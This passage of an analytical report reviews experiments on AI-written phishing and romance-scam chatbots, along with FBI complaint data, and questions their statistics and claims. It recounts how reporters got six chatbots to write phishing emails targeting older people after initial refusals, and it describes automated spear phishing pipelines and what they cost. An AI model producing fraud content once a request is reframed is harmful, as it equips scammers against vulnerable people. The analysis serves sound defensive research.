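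Work's lead over hobbies in clicks is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. If 19% is the right figure for hobbies, the figure for work could be anywhere in an interval from about 22% to 57%. The rankings are less decisive than the clicks. Work ranked significantly above social media, but its lead over hobbies could be due to chance.

### Why work messages did best

One participant, who helped people with records at work, was most tempted by a message about that task. A banker at a credit union said a fake alert looked just like the fraud alerts at work. Doing what such messages ask is part of the reader's job, while a message about a hobby usually offers something the reader can ignore without consequence. Paubox adds that work messages arrive constantly, carry authority and often require a quick response.

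The experiment can't separate these explanations because the kind of story changed along with the topic. For example, a security warning fits an employer better than a gardening club. To test whether the workplace itself makes people trust a message, a study would need equal numbers of warnings, requests and offers for every topic.

The social media messages were also based on poor material. In the example that Francia and colleagues print, the post was about pepper plants, and few strangers have a plausible reason to text somebody about those. A longer record of someone's posts that mentioned friends, trips and purchases might have given the writers much better stories, so the 17% is a weak guide to what a criminal could do with a full social media account.

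Messages about work may also have been the most convincing partly because of where the participants worked. Most were affiliated with the university, and the students who wrote the human messages were university students themselves. Both the students and GPT-4 could write about a large, well-known institution without knowing much about any one person in it. A plumber in a firm of six might be harder to fool with a message based on a line or two of information.

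Francia and colleagues report that managers found workplace messages more persuasive and that technical staff looked more closely at links and senders. The study had 25 people spread over many occupations, so each group can have had only a few members, and these differences are little more than an idea for a later study.

### The coworker claim

The 2.3 figure for messages that mention a coworker, which KSL attributed to the university, doesn't match any of the topic results. The stated click rate for work was 2.0 times the rate for hobbies and 2.2 times the rate for social media, with odds ratios of 2.6 and 3.0.

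Without the counts, the ratio of 2.3 is hard to interpret. Suppose participants accepted 14 of 30 messages that mentioned a coworker and 6 of 30 from a generic organization. The ratio would be 2.3, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.0 to 5.3. The messages may also have differed in other ways. Nobody told the writers to mention a coworker, and those who thought of it may have been better at inventing stories.

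The survey details that Francia and colleagues list include an occupation and a workplace but no coworkers' names, so a writer who wanted to name a coworker had to make one up. If messages with invented coworkers still did well, an attacker with a real staff list might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

### Details that helped and details that gave the message away

Some participants immediately recognized that the colleague in a message was invented. One said there was no Mike at work, and another knew that nobody named Sarah was on the instructional design team. A third received a message that seemed to come from the boss, but thought the boss would never have written the introduction that way.

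In the interviews, 19 of the 25 participants talked about personal relevance. Seventeen said it had made a message convincing, and 17 said a message had failed because it was irrelevant or slightly off. At least 15 of the 19 must have said both, so it was mostly the same people who fell for one personal detail and rejected another.

A text about a vineyard gardening club appealed to one participant, who thought someone in the community might have sent it. The same person said another message could have come from their ward, a congregation of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Where neighbours and fellow churchgoers regularly text each other about such things, a friendly message from a stranger may seem less unusual than it would elsewhere.

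Other details were out of date or wrongly inferred. A message about dancing reached someone who no longer danced. One participant had no Instagram account, and another didn't deal with the payments that a message asked about. One message offered a hiker a good deal on a trail that was free to use. Someone who had already rescued an animal did not need another. One participant distrusted a message for a different reason. It mentioned studio equipment that they had never put online, so nobody should have known about it.

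The writers made these mistakes because they had to build a whole story from a line or two about a person, and each detail they added could be wrong. But participants also rejected messages that were not specific enough. One complained that there "wasn't enough content in the message body that was specifically directed at me". Attackers who know more about a recipient don't have to guess as much. In the 2026 experiment by Czybik and colleagues, software searched the web for information about each recipient before an LLM wrote the email, and the personalized emails got almost three times the click rate of generic ones. So real details help on balance, at least when a program has looked them up.

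Francia and colleagues do not break the mistakes down by author in the preprint, so it is unclear whether such mistakes exposed GPT-4's messages more often than the students'. A breakdown would have been useful because a student short of time may leave a story vague, while an LLM readily fills it with plausible guesses at names and events.

### Links, texts, urgency and offers

Participants also disagreed about most of the other features they mentioned.

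| Feature | People it persuaded | People it put off |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relevance, or the lack of it | 17 | 17 |
| The link | 16 | 10 (shortened links) |
| The supposed sender | 7 | 17 |
| A reward | 7 (realistic) | 6 (too good to be true) |
| Urgency or fear | 2 | 6 |
| Text message as the channel | 1 | most of the 9 others who mentioned it |
| Factual mistakes | 0 | 7 |

These figures count the people who mentioned a subject, so they do not measure how strongly each feature affected clicking. Only someone whose messages contained a factual mistake could complain about one. The quotations need even more care because at least eight come from the person who liked the gardening club. That participant also appears under rewards, style and the choice of channel.

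Six participants were less likely to click when an address was misspelled, which is a sensible rule. Two were reassured by HTTPS at the start of a link. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, but it doesn't show that the people who run the site are honest, and scam sites can easily use it too.

Ten participants commented on the messages arriving by text. Only one found this reassuring, because texts from the city government were normal in that person's city. Most of the others didn't expect a text from that sender. One participant's employer had warned staff that all genuine messages would come by email, and another participant used Slack or WhatsApp with colleagues and hardly ever texted them. Some were inclined to believe the content and were suspicious only because it came by text.

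Messages about work still did best, even though employers were among the senders that participants least expected to text them. The messages didn't show a sender's number, which may have helped the ones about work. The same stories might have done better by email.

Urgency persuaded two participants and put off six. Several recognised it as a trick, and one said that such messages try to get you to "shut off your logical brain". This is weak evidence that urgency fails in practice, because it is supposed to work on people who react before they think, and the participants were in no hurry. One of the two it persuaded described reading a warning quickly and clicking because it might be important, which is the reaction a scammer wants. People who disapprove of urgency in an interview may well react the same way to a message on their phone.

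Rewards were convincing when they were modest. One participant liked an offer because it wasn't "a crazy insane offer", and another doubted that anyone would be developer of the month four times a year. Some people were wary of anything free. One participant was drawn to a reward connected with something they had put a lot of time into.

Francia and colleagues note that the same feature could attract one person and repel another, and that Heiding's team had found this too in an earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). Because that experiment measured clicks on real emails, the agreement makes it less likely that the contradictions arose from having participants sort messages on paper. Still, people are not always right about why they did something. The interviews can suggest causes but not establish them, because the BYU researchers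 did not give participants two versions of a message that differed only in urgency or only in the link.

### The guesses about authorship

When participants marked the messages they thought AI had written, they were right about 156 of the 300.

| | Guessed AI | Guessed human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote it | 78 | 72 |
| A student wrote it | 72 | 78 |

Someone tossing a coin for each message would expect 150 correct answers. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the participants' accuracy:

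0.52 ± 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 300) = 0.52 ± 0.057

The interval runs from about 46% to 58%, which includes 50%. In 300 coin tosses, the number of heads would differ from 150 by at least six about half the time. The formula treats the 300 guesses as independent, though they were not quite independent.

The 52% accuracy figure is firmer than the click comparison between GPT-4 and the students. Both rest on the same 300 messages and the same 25 people, but the 52% is an average over all 300 messages, while the click gap is the difference between two halves of them, which leaves more uncertainty. Paubox also considers the accuracy figure firmer, but mistakenly explains this by saying that it rests on 300 individual judgments while the click comparison is between groups. Based on the upper end of the interval for accuracy, any skill the participants had as a group probably added less than eight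 percentage points over guessing.

Participants marked 150 messages as AI-written, an average of six of twelve per person. That was exactly the true number, although the researchers had not told them how many there were. Many participants may have assumed an even split, a natural guess in an experiment, but an exact match would still take some luck.

According to KSL, the university's release concluded that "you may no longer be able to recognize AI-generated phishing" by how it is written. The data support this for GPT-4 and these 25 people. However, "no longer" implies that people once could, and the researchers had no earlier result to compare. People may have been able to recognise the output of older models, or they may never have been good at it.

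### Why intuition failed

Francia told the Daily Herald that people were more inclined to say they had no idea than to give a reason. In the interviews, 12 of the 25 people said something similar. The others had rules, but many of the rules contradicted each other.

The clearest difference was in emojis, which appeared in 66% of GPT-4's messages and only 2% of the students'. A participant who labeled messages containing emojis as AI-written and the rest as human-written would have been right about 66% of GPT-4's messages and 98% of the students'. With equal numbers of each, that is 82% overall, or nearly ten out of twelve.

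Only five participants mentioned emojis when explaining their guesses. Two thought emojis meant AI, while three took them as a sign of a human because they weren't sure that AI could use them. Anyone who strictly followed the second rule would have been right about 18% of the time. If all five had strictly followed their own rules, they would have averaged about 44%, which is worse than chance. A group average near 50% can therefore include some people who did very well and others who did very badly, although probably nobody followed either rule that strictly.

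Length was another useful clue. GPT-4's messages averaged 338 characters, compared with 238 for the students' messages. Four participants correctly guessed that the longer messages came from AI. But part of the difference in length may have come from the small text box that only the students used.

Francia and colleagues tested whether emojis, length and links that the researchers had supplied predicted when participants guessed correctly, and found that they did not (p = 0.33). In the preprint, the researchers describe this as no significant ability to use these features to distinguish the two sources. That wording is easy to misread, because the features separated the two sets of messages rather well, as the emoji rule shows, but the participants failed to use them.

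Some of the more popular rules for spotting AI could not have worked. Eight participants relied on personalization, taking impersonal messages to be from AI or personal ones to be from people, but GPT-4 and the students had received the same personal details. Ten mentioned style, but they variously described AI as too formal, too informal, too generic or too perfect. One participant ruled out AI for a message that pressed for immediate action, because they did not think AI could do that. Another hoped that the worse messages were the AI ones. GPT-4's messages ranked about level with the students', so marking the worst half as AI would have been no better than guessing.

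Spelling and grammar mistakes might have been a better guide, and three participants did treat them as signs of a human writer. However, the researchers had screened the students' messages and supplied the missing links, which removed some of the best evidence that a person had written a message in a hurry.

The participants also had little experience with AI-written text so soon after ChatGPT appeared, and some did not know whether an AI could personalize a message. Nobody told them after each guess whether they were right, so they could not learn from their mistakes. People who have since read many AI-written emails may guess more accurately, or they may only feel more confident in their guesses.

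Francia and colleagues connect their result to research on other kinds of writing. In some of that work, readers took first-person pronouns, contractions and family topics as signs of a human author. These signs were unreliable, and AI text tuned to seem human often seemed more human to readers than text written by people. The BYU messages were not tuned this way, yet participants still performed at chance when judging who wrote them.

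The experiment by Czybik and colleagues, which measured real clicks in 2026, gives indirect support. It compared personalized emails with generic ones written by either humans or an LLM, and the personalized emails had a similar advantage over both kinds. Human authorship therefore gave the generic emails no great advantage, whatever recipients noticed about their style.

### What software could detect

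For the journal article, the BYU researchers tested whether a computer could tell which of the same 300 messages GPT-4 wrote and which the students wrote. According to Paubox, they first converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its wording, so that similar texts have similar numbers. They then used these lists to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort messages. It reached a balanced accuracy of 88.7%.

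Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI messages and the share of human messages that a program labels correctly. A program therefore can't score well just by always choosing the more common group. Here the groups were equal, so 88.7% means about 266 correct answers out of 300, compared with 156 for the participants.

The researchers took three precautions to make the test harder. They gave all the messages the same kind of link, since otherwise the program could have learned that a TinyURL address usually meant the writer was a student who had left a placeholder. They removed the emojis. They also tested the program only on messages for participants whose messages were not in its training data, because GPT-4 had answered each instruction more than once, and two answers to the same instruction can be nearly identical. A program trained on one would have little trouble classifying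 the other.

Some shortcuts may still have been available to the program. GPT-4's messages were about 40% longer, and Paubox mentions no correction for length. The training and test sets had different participants, but one student could write for up to four people, so the same student's writing habits may have appeared in both.

The comparison with participants doesn't establish Paubox's suggestion that the pattern "sits below human perception". The program learned from messages labelled with the right answers, and the participants had no such practice. Some of the pattern, such as the use of emoji, is also visible to anyone. A fairer comparison would show people a hundred labelled messages first and then test them on new ones.

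The classifier learned to distinguish messages by one model, given one form of instruction, from messages by one group of students. As Paubox also points out, this does not make it a general detector of AI writing. Another model or instruction could leave different traces. According to Paubox, the article also cites research in which rewording AI text considerably weakened several detection tools.

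Even if the program matched its 88.7% result elsewhere, most of its warnings could be wrong where AI-written messages are rare. If 50 of 1,000 messages came from an AI and the program classified 88.7% of each kind correctly, it would catch about 44 of the 50. It would also flag about 107 of the 950 that people wrote, so roughly seven in ten warnings would be false.

Detecting AI-written messages is a different task from detecting phishing. A message correctly flagged as AI-written may not be fraudulent, since shops, employers and doctors' offices now use LLMs for ordinary texts. Criminals can also still write scams themselves. All 300 messages in the BYU set were scams, so the classifier never had to tell a scam from a genuine message.

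## Experiments that sent messages or held conversations

Unlike the BYU team, other researchers have sent people AI-written phishing emails and counted the clicks. In two of these experiments, skilled people also wrote spear phishing emails for comparison, and the results seem to conflict. Fully automated emails did as well as those by human experts in one experiment, but in the other their click rate was less than half that of emails a researcher wrote by hand.

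### An exercise for 7,741 university employees

Czybik and colleagues presented the larger experiment at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They sent one phishing email to each of 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training. Employees could not opt out, so the sample included guarded people who would never volunteer for a study like BYU's. But a week before the first email went out, the university warned staff that there would be an exercise and told them to delete anything suspicious.

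The researchers tested what an attacker could do with only a list of email addresses. Their software searched the web for each address, summarized the results in a profile and wrote an email based on it. It found public information about 4,010 employees. The researchers randomly chose 100 of these to receive handwritten spear phishing emails and another 600 to receive generic emails. The remaining 3,310 received emails written by the software. All 3,731 employees without public information received a generic email.

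A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 handwritten emails, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. The human-written generic email was a password-reset notice adapted from the university's earlier training. The AI-written generic email invited staff to take a survey, and the researchers chose it as the best of three drafts by GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4.

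| Email | Clicks among all recipients | Clicks among recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
| Generic, AI-written | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) |
| Spear phishing, automated | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Spear phishing, handwritten | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |

These click rates are shares of delivered emails. Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for automated spear phishing, which is 330 clicks divided by 3,310 emails sent, but their other three rates use delivered emails.

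The researchers also write that personalization with an LLM almost triples the click rate. But most of the generic emails in that comparison went to people without public information, who clicked on generic phishing less often than people with it (3.6% against 5.9%). Employees who appear nowhere on the web may use their university mailbox less. Among staff with public information, whom the researchers assigned at random, the click rate was 10.4% for automated spear phishing and 5.9% for generic phishing, a ratio of about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5). Personalization clearly helped, but it came closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it. The difference between automated spear phishing and the AI-written generic email alone (10.4% against 6.8%) narrowly misses statistical significance.

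For generic phishing, authorship made no detectable difference. The human-written email was ahead by 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 points in the AI's favour to 1.6 in the human's. This interval is far narrower than BYU's, but the comparison used only one email of each kind, sent to thousands of recipients. The emails, a password reset and a staff survey, differed in topic as well as authorship, and staff had seen similar password notices in earlier training.

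The software's emails were least effective when it had the most information about a target. The click rate was 12.7% for targets with short profiles, 12.1% for those with medium ones and 6.3% for those with long ones. The researchers attribute this to the software's tendency to paraphrase long profiles and stray from their subject, which made the emails less concrete. One of their measurements supports this only weakly, because although emails typically reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one, 17% of a long profile can still be more words than 18% of a shorter one.

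People with long profiles may also have differed from the other recipients. Many are probably established academics, who receive plenty of unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations, and the software wrote many emails of that sort. They clicked on generic phishing about as often as others with public information, so they were apparently no more cautious in general, but they may have been tired of invitations.

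Automating 4,010 emails cost about $120 in web searches and model use, or $0.03 per email and roughly $0.30 per click. The researcher who wrote by hand needed about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The $0.03 excludes the labour of building the software, which an attacker would have to do only once.

### Four groups of about 25

Heiding and colleagues published their much smaller experiment in 2026, but it took place two years earlier. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, had already reported the same click rates. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and assigned them at random to four groups. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

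| Group | What each person received | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The same adapted spam email | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human experts | The same expert-written email | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Full automation | An individual AI-written email | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| AI with human help | An individual AI-written email that people checked and could edit | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The participants had stated their university and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would track clicks. They were therefore expecting strangers to email them about their interests, which may partly explain why more than half of them clicked. These details also helped the software find the right person. Its profiles were accurate and sufficient for 88% of the targets and described somebody else for 4%.

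With so few people in each group, the click rates are very uncertain. For 54% in a group of 25, the standard formula gives:

0.54 ± 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 25) = 0.54 ± 0.20

The 95% confidence interval around a 54% result in a group of 25 runs from about 34% to 74%. The interval is wider for the difference between two such groups, and for full automation and the human experts it runs from about 28 points in the humans' favour to 27 in the AI's. Their results were almost the same, but the experiment doesn't show that they are equally effective. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a large effect, and a group of 25 is enough to detect the gap between 12% and 54%.

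The AI-written emails did better than the control email, but AI authorship cannot explain the gap, since the experts' email did better by just as much. The control email was adapted from real spam and advertised a paid workshop. It suited an academic audience but contained nothing about the individual recipient. The experts' email used the recipient's name and offered a place in a research project at a well-known university, while the AI-written emails drew on the recipient's own work. The control email therefore had a different offer and supposed sender as well as less personalization. When asked for their reasons, about 40% of participants in the AI groups said that personalization had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

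The experts, who were the researchers themselves, wrote one email broad enough to interest students and researchers in any field and sent it to the whole group. In 11 of the 24 copies, a formatting error turned much of the text into a link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended (38%). The difference could be due to chance, but it makes the experts' true click rate even less certain.

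Human help made little difference to the results of the AI-written emails, which were 54% without it and 56% with it. That gain is far too small to measure with groups of this size. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails, mostly by a word or two, and corrected the background research for 8%. This took an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email.

### The claim of a fiftyfold profit

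Heiding and colleagues also estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. Their model of an attacker's earnings amounts to this:

profit per hour = emails per hour × (click rate × share of clicks that earn money × payoff − cost per email) − hourly wage

In the middle scenario, 2.35% of clicks earn the attacker $136 each, and the attacker gives up the $2.25 an hour, roughly the global average wage, that an ordinary job would have paid. An attacker using software that needs one minute per email then earns $98 an hour, while an expert who needs 30 minutes per email earns $1.20 an hour.

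However, the experts in the experiment did not spend 30 minutes on each recipient, because all 24 recipients got the same email. Dividing the half hour among them in the formula gives about $80 an hour for the experts, compared with $98 for the AI. The researchers argue, reasonably, that such an email would not suit a large and varied audience. But the model combines the click rate of a shared email with the labour cost of individually written ones, which exaggerates the advantage of automation for a small group of similar people.

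The 2.35% is also a guess, taken from legitimate online marketing because the researchers found no credible figure for phishing. Their estimates of hourly profit are probably too high because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money. They estimate that the system would cost about $16,000 to build, and that in the middle scenario an attacker would have to target almost 10,000 people to recover that cost. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, especially since Czybik and colleagues found a similar cost per email with different software.

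### Why automation matched experts in only one experiment

At Braunschweig, the click rate was 14 points higher for handwritten spear phishing emails than for automated ones. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the two rates were equal. Chance alone could explain the difference between these results. Heiding and colleagues had groups of 25, so a true difference of 14 points is well within the margin of error, and they would have needed about 195 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The odds of a click at Braunschweig were 2.8 times as high for handwritten emails as for automated ones, which is inside the smaller experiment's 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 3.1. A direct test of whether the two odds ratios differ gives a p-value of about 0.10.

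The Braunschweig result is less certain than a sample of 7,741 suggests. Only 99 people received a human-written email, so the interval for the 24.2% runs from about 17% to 34%. One person wrote all of these emails, and another expert might have done much better or worse.

The human writers also had different tasks. The researcher at Braunschweig wrote to each person individually, using the same sort of information as the software. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, only the software tailored its emails to each person. Its emails could have been less skilfully written than the experts' and still have done as well because they were more personal. This would explain why the two results differ without relying on chance, and it would mean that nobody has yet shown automation to be as good as an expert who writes to one person at a time.

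The choice of model is another plausible reason. Czybik and colleagues ran small models on their own hardware, partly to protect employees' privacy and partly because a secretive attacker might do the same. The largest had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest commercial models of 2024. When Czybik's team tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than the local models, but they did not test whether better profiles led to more clicks. Heiding's team see their result as a sign of progress, since human writers had beaten GPT-4 in their 2023 experiment.

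The information available about each target also matters, but it explains the conflict less well. The software at Braunschweig started with only an email address, while participants in the smaller experiment had supplied their university and field. But the researcher at Braunschweig was limited to five web pages per person, like the software, and still got more than twice its click rate. A lack of information would lower both rates, so it could explain the researcher's lead only if people use limited information better than small models do, which is again a difference in skill.

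Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested the effect of information about the recipient more directly in a follow-up to the BYU pilot. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for details of their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight emails for each person. The emails used four levels of detail, from the workplace alone up to the name of a coworker and a shared project. Participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing and chose what they would do with each one. With each additional level, the odds that a participant said they would click rose by 28%, so they roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Wrong or vague details still aroused suspicion, as they had in the pilot.

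More detail helped in this survey but not at Braunschweig, probably because the details came from different sources. The survey participants typed in their own job duties and projects, so the information was correct and relevant to their work. The Braunschweig software had to identify which parts of a web page were about the target and which of those were important.

The survey is probably also the source of KSL's coworker claim and its figure of 2.3. Francia and colleagues found that participants more often said they would click when a named person referred to a real coworker than when the email came from a department or organization, which is almost exactly the comparison KSL reported. If so, the figure comes from the 180 survey participants rather than the 25 people in the pilot. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the effect of detail, because GPT-4o chose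 the senders and the researchers added the comparison after collecting the data.

Click rates may all have been lower at Braunschweig because staff there had been through phishing training and knew that an exercise was coming, while participants in the other experiment had signed up to receive emails. But each experiment drew the recipients of human-written and AI-written spear phishing from the same pool. Caution would change the comparison only if it made people reject one kind more than the other, and neither team tested that.

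The difference in the human writers' task seems the most important of these explanations, followed closely by the weaker models at Braunschweig. Chance could have produced much of the remaining difference. A decisive experiment would give a strong model and several skilled people the same information, have each write individual emails, and send them to at least a couple of hundred people per group.

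### Six chatbots and 108 older volunteers

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a test on older people, which its reporters worked on with Fred Heiding, then at Harvard. The insurance magazine Carrier Management (2025) republished the article on 15 September 2025. Heiding and Lermen (2025) give the academic account in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*

The reporters first tried to get phishing emails from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The chatbots mostly refused when a request made clear that the intention was to defraud older people. All six wrote such emails after the reporters changed their approach, and the refusals were inconsistent from one conversation to the next. Google said it had retrained Gemini after Reuters reported the results.

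Heiding and Lermen tested refusals more systematically, sending 40 requests to a model from each of the same six companies. Another AI model judged whether the answers contained usable phishing content. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more of the test's four categories. A refusal by one model is therefore a limited obstacle to someone who can switch to another. This part of the research did not measure how well the resulting emails work.

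For the click test, the reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. They left Gemini out because there were too few volunteers to test six chatbots. The 108 volunteers, from two organizations in California, had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three of them. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 18%.

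Reuters mentions for context that 5.8% of the simulated phishing emails that clients of the security company Proofpoint sent to their own employees succeeded. This is a share of emails, while the study's 11% is a share of people. The equivalent figure for the study is 4.5%, because the volunteers clicked on 12 of the 268 emails they received. The two audiences were very different, so the lower figure does not show that the AI-written emails were weak.

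The volunteers received no human-written emails, so their clicks cannot show whether AI made the phishing more effective. The clicks also cannot show how the chatbots rank, as Reuters points out. Meta AI's emails got eight of the twelve clicks, Grok's three and Claude's one, while ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's got none. But only 33 emails came from ChatGPT, and zero clicks out of 33 is compatible with a true click rate of up to about 10%, while the observed rate for Meta AI's emails was about 9%.

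An 85-year-old retired doctor was among those who clicked, in his case on an email about discounts for seniors. He could not explain why he clicked, and told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount. The BYU participants usually had reasons for their choices, but they were looking for them. Some real clicks may happen with hardly any thought, and an interview about printed messages would miss those.

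### A week of conversation

A phishing email has to persuade in a single message, but in a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster befriends someone for weeks or months before recommending a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM could build trust in this way. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

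The AI partner persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app and the human partner persuaded 18%, which corresponds to ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value in the main text. Every volunteer received both requests, so only those who installed exactly one app show which partner was more persuasive. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people favoured the AI and nobody favoured the human. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four had refused the AI's app, the split would be seven to one and the p-value about 0.07, so the difference is statistically significant only if all four installed both apps.

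The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity tool. Swapping the apps for half of the volunteers would have removed this problem.

The results for trust are firmer. On questionnaires at the end of the week, volunteers gave the AI partner higher overall trust scores than the human one (p = 0.007), and they sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener. The human partners were university recruits, not professional fraudsters, and they had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal working day. A person with other duties may well lose interest in a stranger by the fourth day, while a program can give everyone equal attention. The experiment therefore compared patience as much as persuasiveness, but patience is a real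 advantage in this kind of scam.

Ten of the 32 people who began the main study withdrew, and the rest kept talking because they had been told to chat every day. A real fraudster has to hold people's attention without such an instruction, so the 46% does not measure how many strangers would keep talking until the fraudster made the request.

When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one saw it coming. That may explain why the volunteers felt the signs had been obvious, but not how they picked correctly before being told which partner was the AI. The week of conversation evidently contained real clues, which people did not act on until they had a reason to look. The BYU participants knew that AI had written some of their messages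 and were still right only 52% of the time, so a short text probably offers far fewer clues than a week of chat.

### How BYU compares

The table gives the human and AI results from each experiment. For the spear phishing study by Heiding and colleagues, it shows the expert and fully automated groups.

| Experiment | What counts as success | Human | AI | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
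| BYU pilot, 25 people | Stated click, per message | 21% | 28% | Small sample; researchers supplied most of the students' links |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic phishing, 3,653 people | Real click, per delivered email | 4.1% | 3.7% | One email of each kind, with different stories |
| Czybik and colleagues, spear phishing, 3,276 people | Real click, per delivered email | 24.2% | 10.4% | One human writer; small AI models |
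| Heiding and colleagues, 50 people | Real click, per recipient | 54% | 54% | Small sample; experts sent everyone the same email |
| Heiding and Lermen, 108 people | Real click, per recipient | None tested | 11% | No human-written emails |
| Gressel and colleagues, 22 people | App installed, per person | 18% | 46% | Small sample; different apps |

Comparing percentages between rows would be misleading. BYU's 28% is higher than the 10.4% for automated spear phishing at Braunschweig, but that doesn't mean GPT-4's messages were more convincing. BYU participants said what they would do with a printed text message, while Braunschweig staff received emails during a working day, after a warning.

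The human results also depend heavily on who the humans were. AI most clearly outperformed university recruits with six hours of training and most clearly fell short of a senior security researcher. BYU's students were somewhere in between, and GPT-4 roughly matched them. This pattern is consistent with these systems having reached the level of a competent amateur but not reliably that of an expert, although the models and tasks varied too much to be sure.

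The BYU study is the only phishing experiment in the table that used text messages instead of email. A phone number gives fewer clues about the sender than an email address does, and people may read texts more quickly. The email results don't show whether personalization would also roughly double the real click rate of texts.

None of the outcomes involved an actual loss. Someone who follows a link may close the page when it asks for a password, and a volunteer who installs a free app for a new friend might still refuse to send money.

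## What crime records and threat reports show

Experiments can measure how often people click on phishing messages, but not whether criminals use AI to write them or earn more when they do. Evidence on those questions comes from crime complaints, investigations of real attacks and government warnings. People often cite these records for three claims at once: that criminals use AI, that AI lets them send more messages, and that each message is more likely to succeed. Investigators have good evidence that criminals use AI, some evidence that message volume has risen, and very little evidence on whether each message succeeds more often.

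### How a complaint becomes "AI-related"

The best-known figure comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where people report online crime. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of the roughly one million complaints IC3 received that year were AI-related, with losses of $893 million. *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026) described the $893 million as money that Americans lost "from AI-related crimes", and AARP, an American organisation for older people, described it as losses from AI-related scams.

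The FBI's "AI Related" label is looser than either description suggests. It is an extra tag, used only for tracking, that the FBI applies when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts review complaints where appropriate and add details such as the type of crime and the size of the loss, but the label's definition does not require anyone to establish that software produced the message, voice or video.

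The label can therefore miss crimes that involved AI and include crimes that did not. A complaint about a fake investment in an AI company would contain a reference to AI even if a person wrote the whole pitch. The FBI says its tags relate to the medium or tool used in a crime, so analysts may leave out such cases, but the definition does not exclude them.

Victims of AI-written text usually have no reason to mention AI. The BYU participants did little better than chance at guessing which messages AI had written. A cloned voice or a fake celebrity video gives a victim something to suspect afterwards, so the label probably misses more text scams than voice or video scams.

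The FBI points out that AI-related complaints account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the AI-related share would also be small if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

### How much of the money is phishing

Very little of the $893 million comes from complaints that the FBI classifies as phishing. The table lists phishing and the four crime types with the largest AI-related losses.

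| Crime type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type | Average loss, AI-related complaints | Average loss, other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | 7.3% | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | 1.0% | $224,100 | $122,500 |
| Tech or customer support | $19.5 million | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,800 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19.0 million | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,400 |
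| Phishing and spoofing | $10.3 million | 4.8% | $12,800 | $1,100 |
| All complaints | $893.3 million | 4.3% | $39,900 | $20,300 |

Phishing accounts for about 1% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. That total is about four times the $216 million that people reported losing to phishing of every kind. Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing complaints were labeled as AI-related.

The crime types in the FBI's breakdown cover only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses. Even if phishing accounted for all of the remaining $95 million, its share of the losses would still be below 12%.

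The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If an AI-written email persuades an accountant to pay a false invoice, the loss can count as business email compromise, which is fraud in which criminals take over or imitate business accounts to obtain payments. The FBI also notes that cryptocurrency investment scams often begin with a text message. The $10.3 million therefore covers only losses from complaints classified as phishing, not every loss that began with a phishing message. The published tables don't contain enough information to calculate that larger total.

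### Earnings and volume in the complaints

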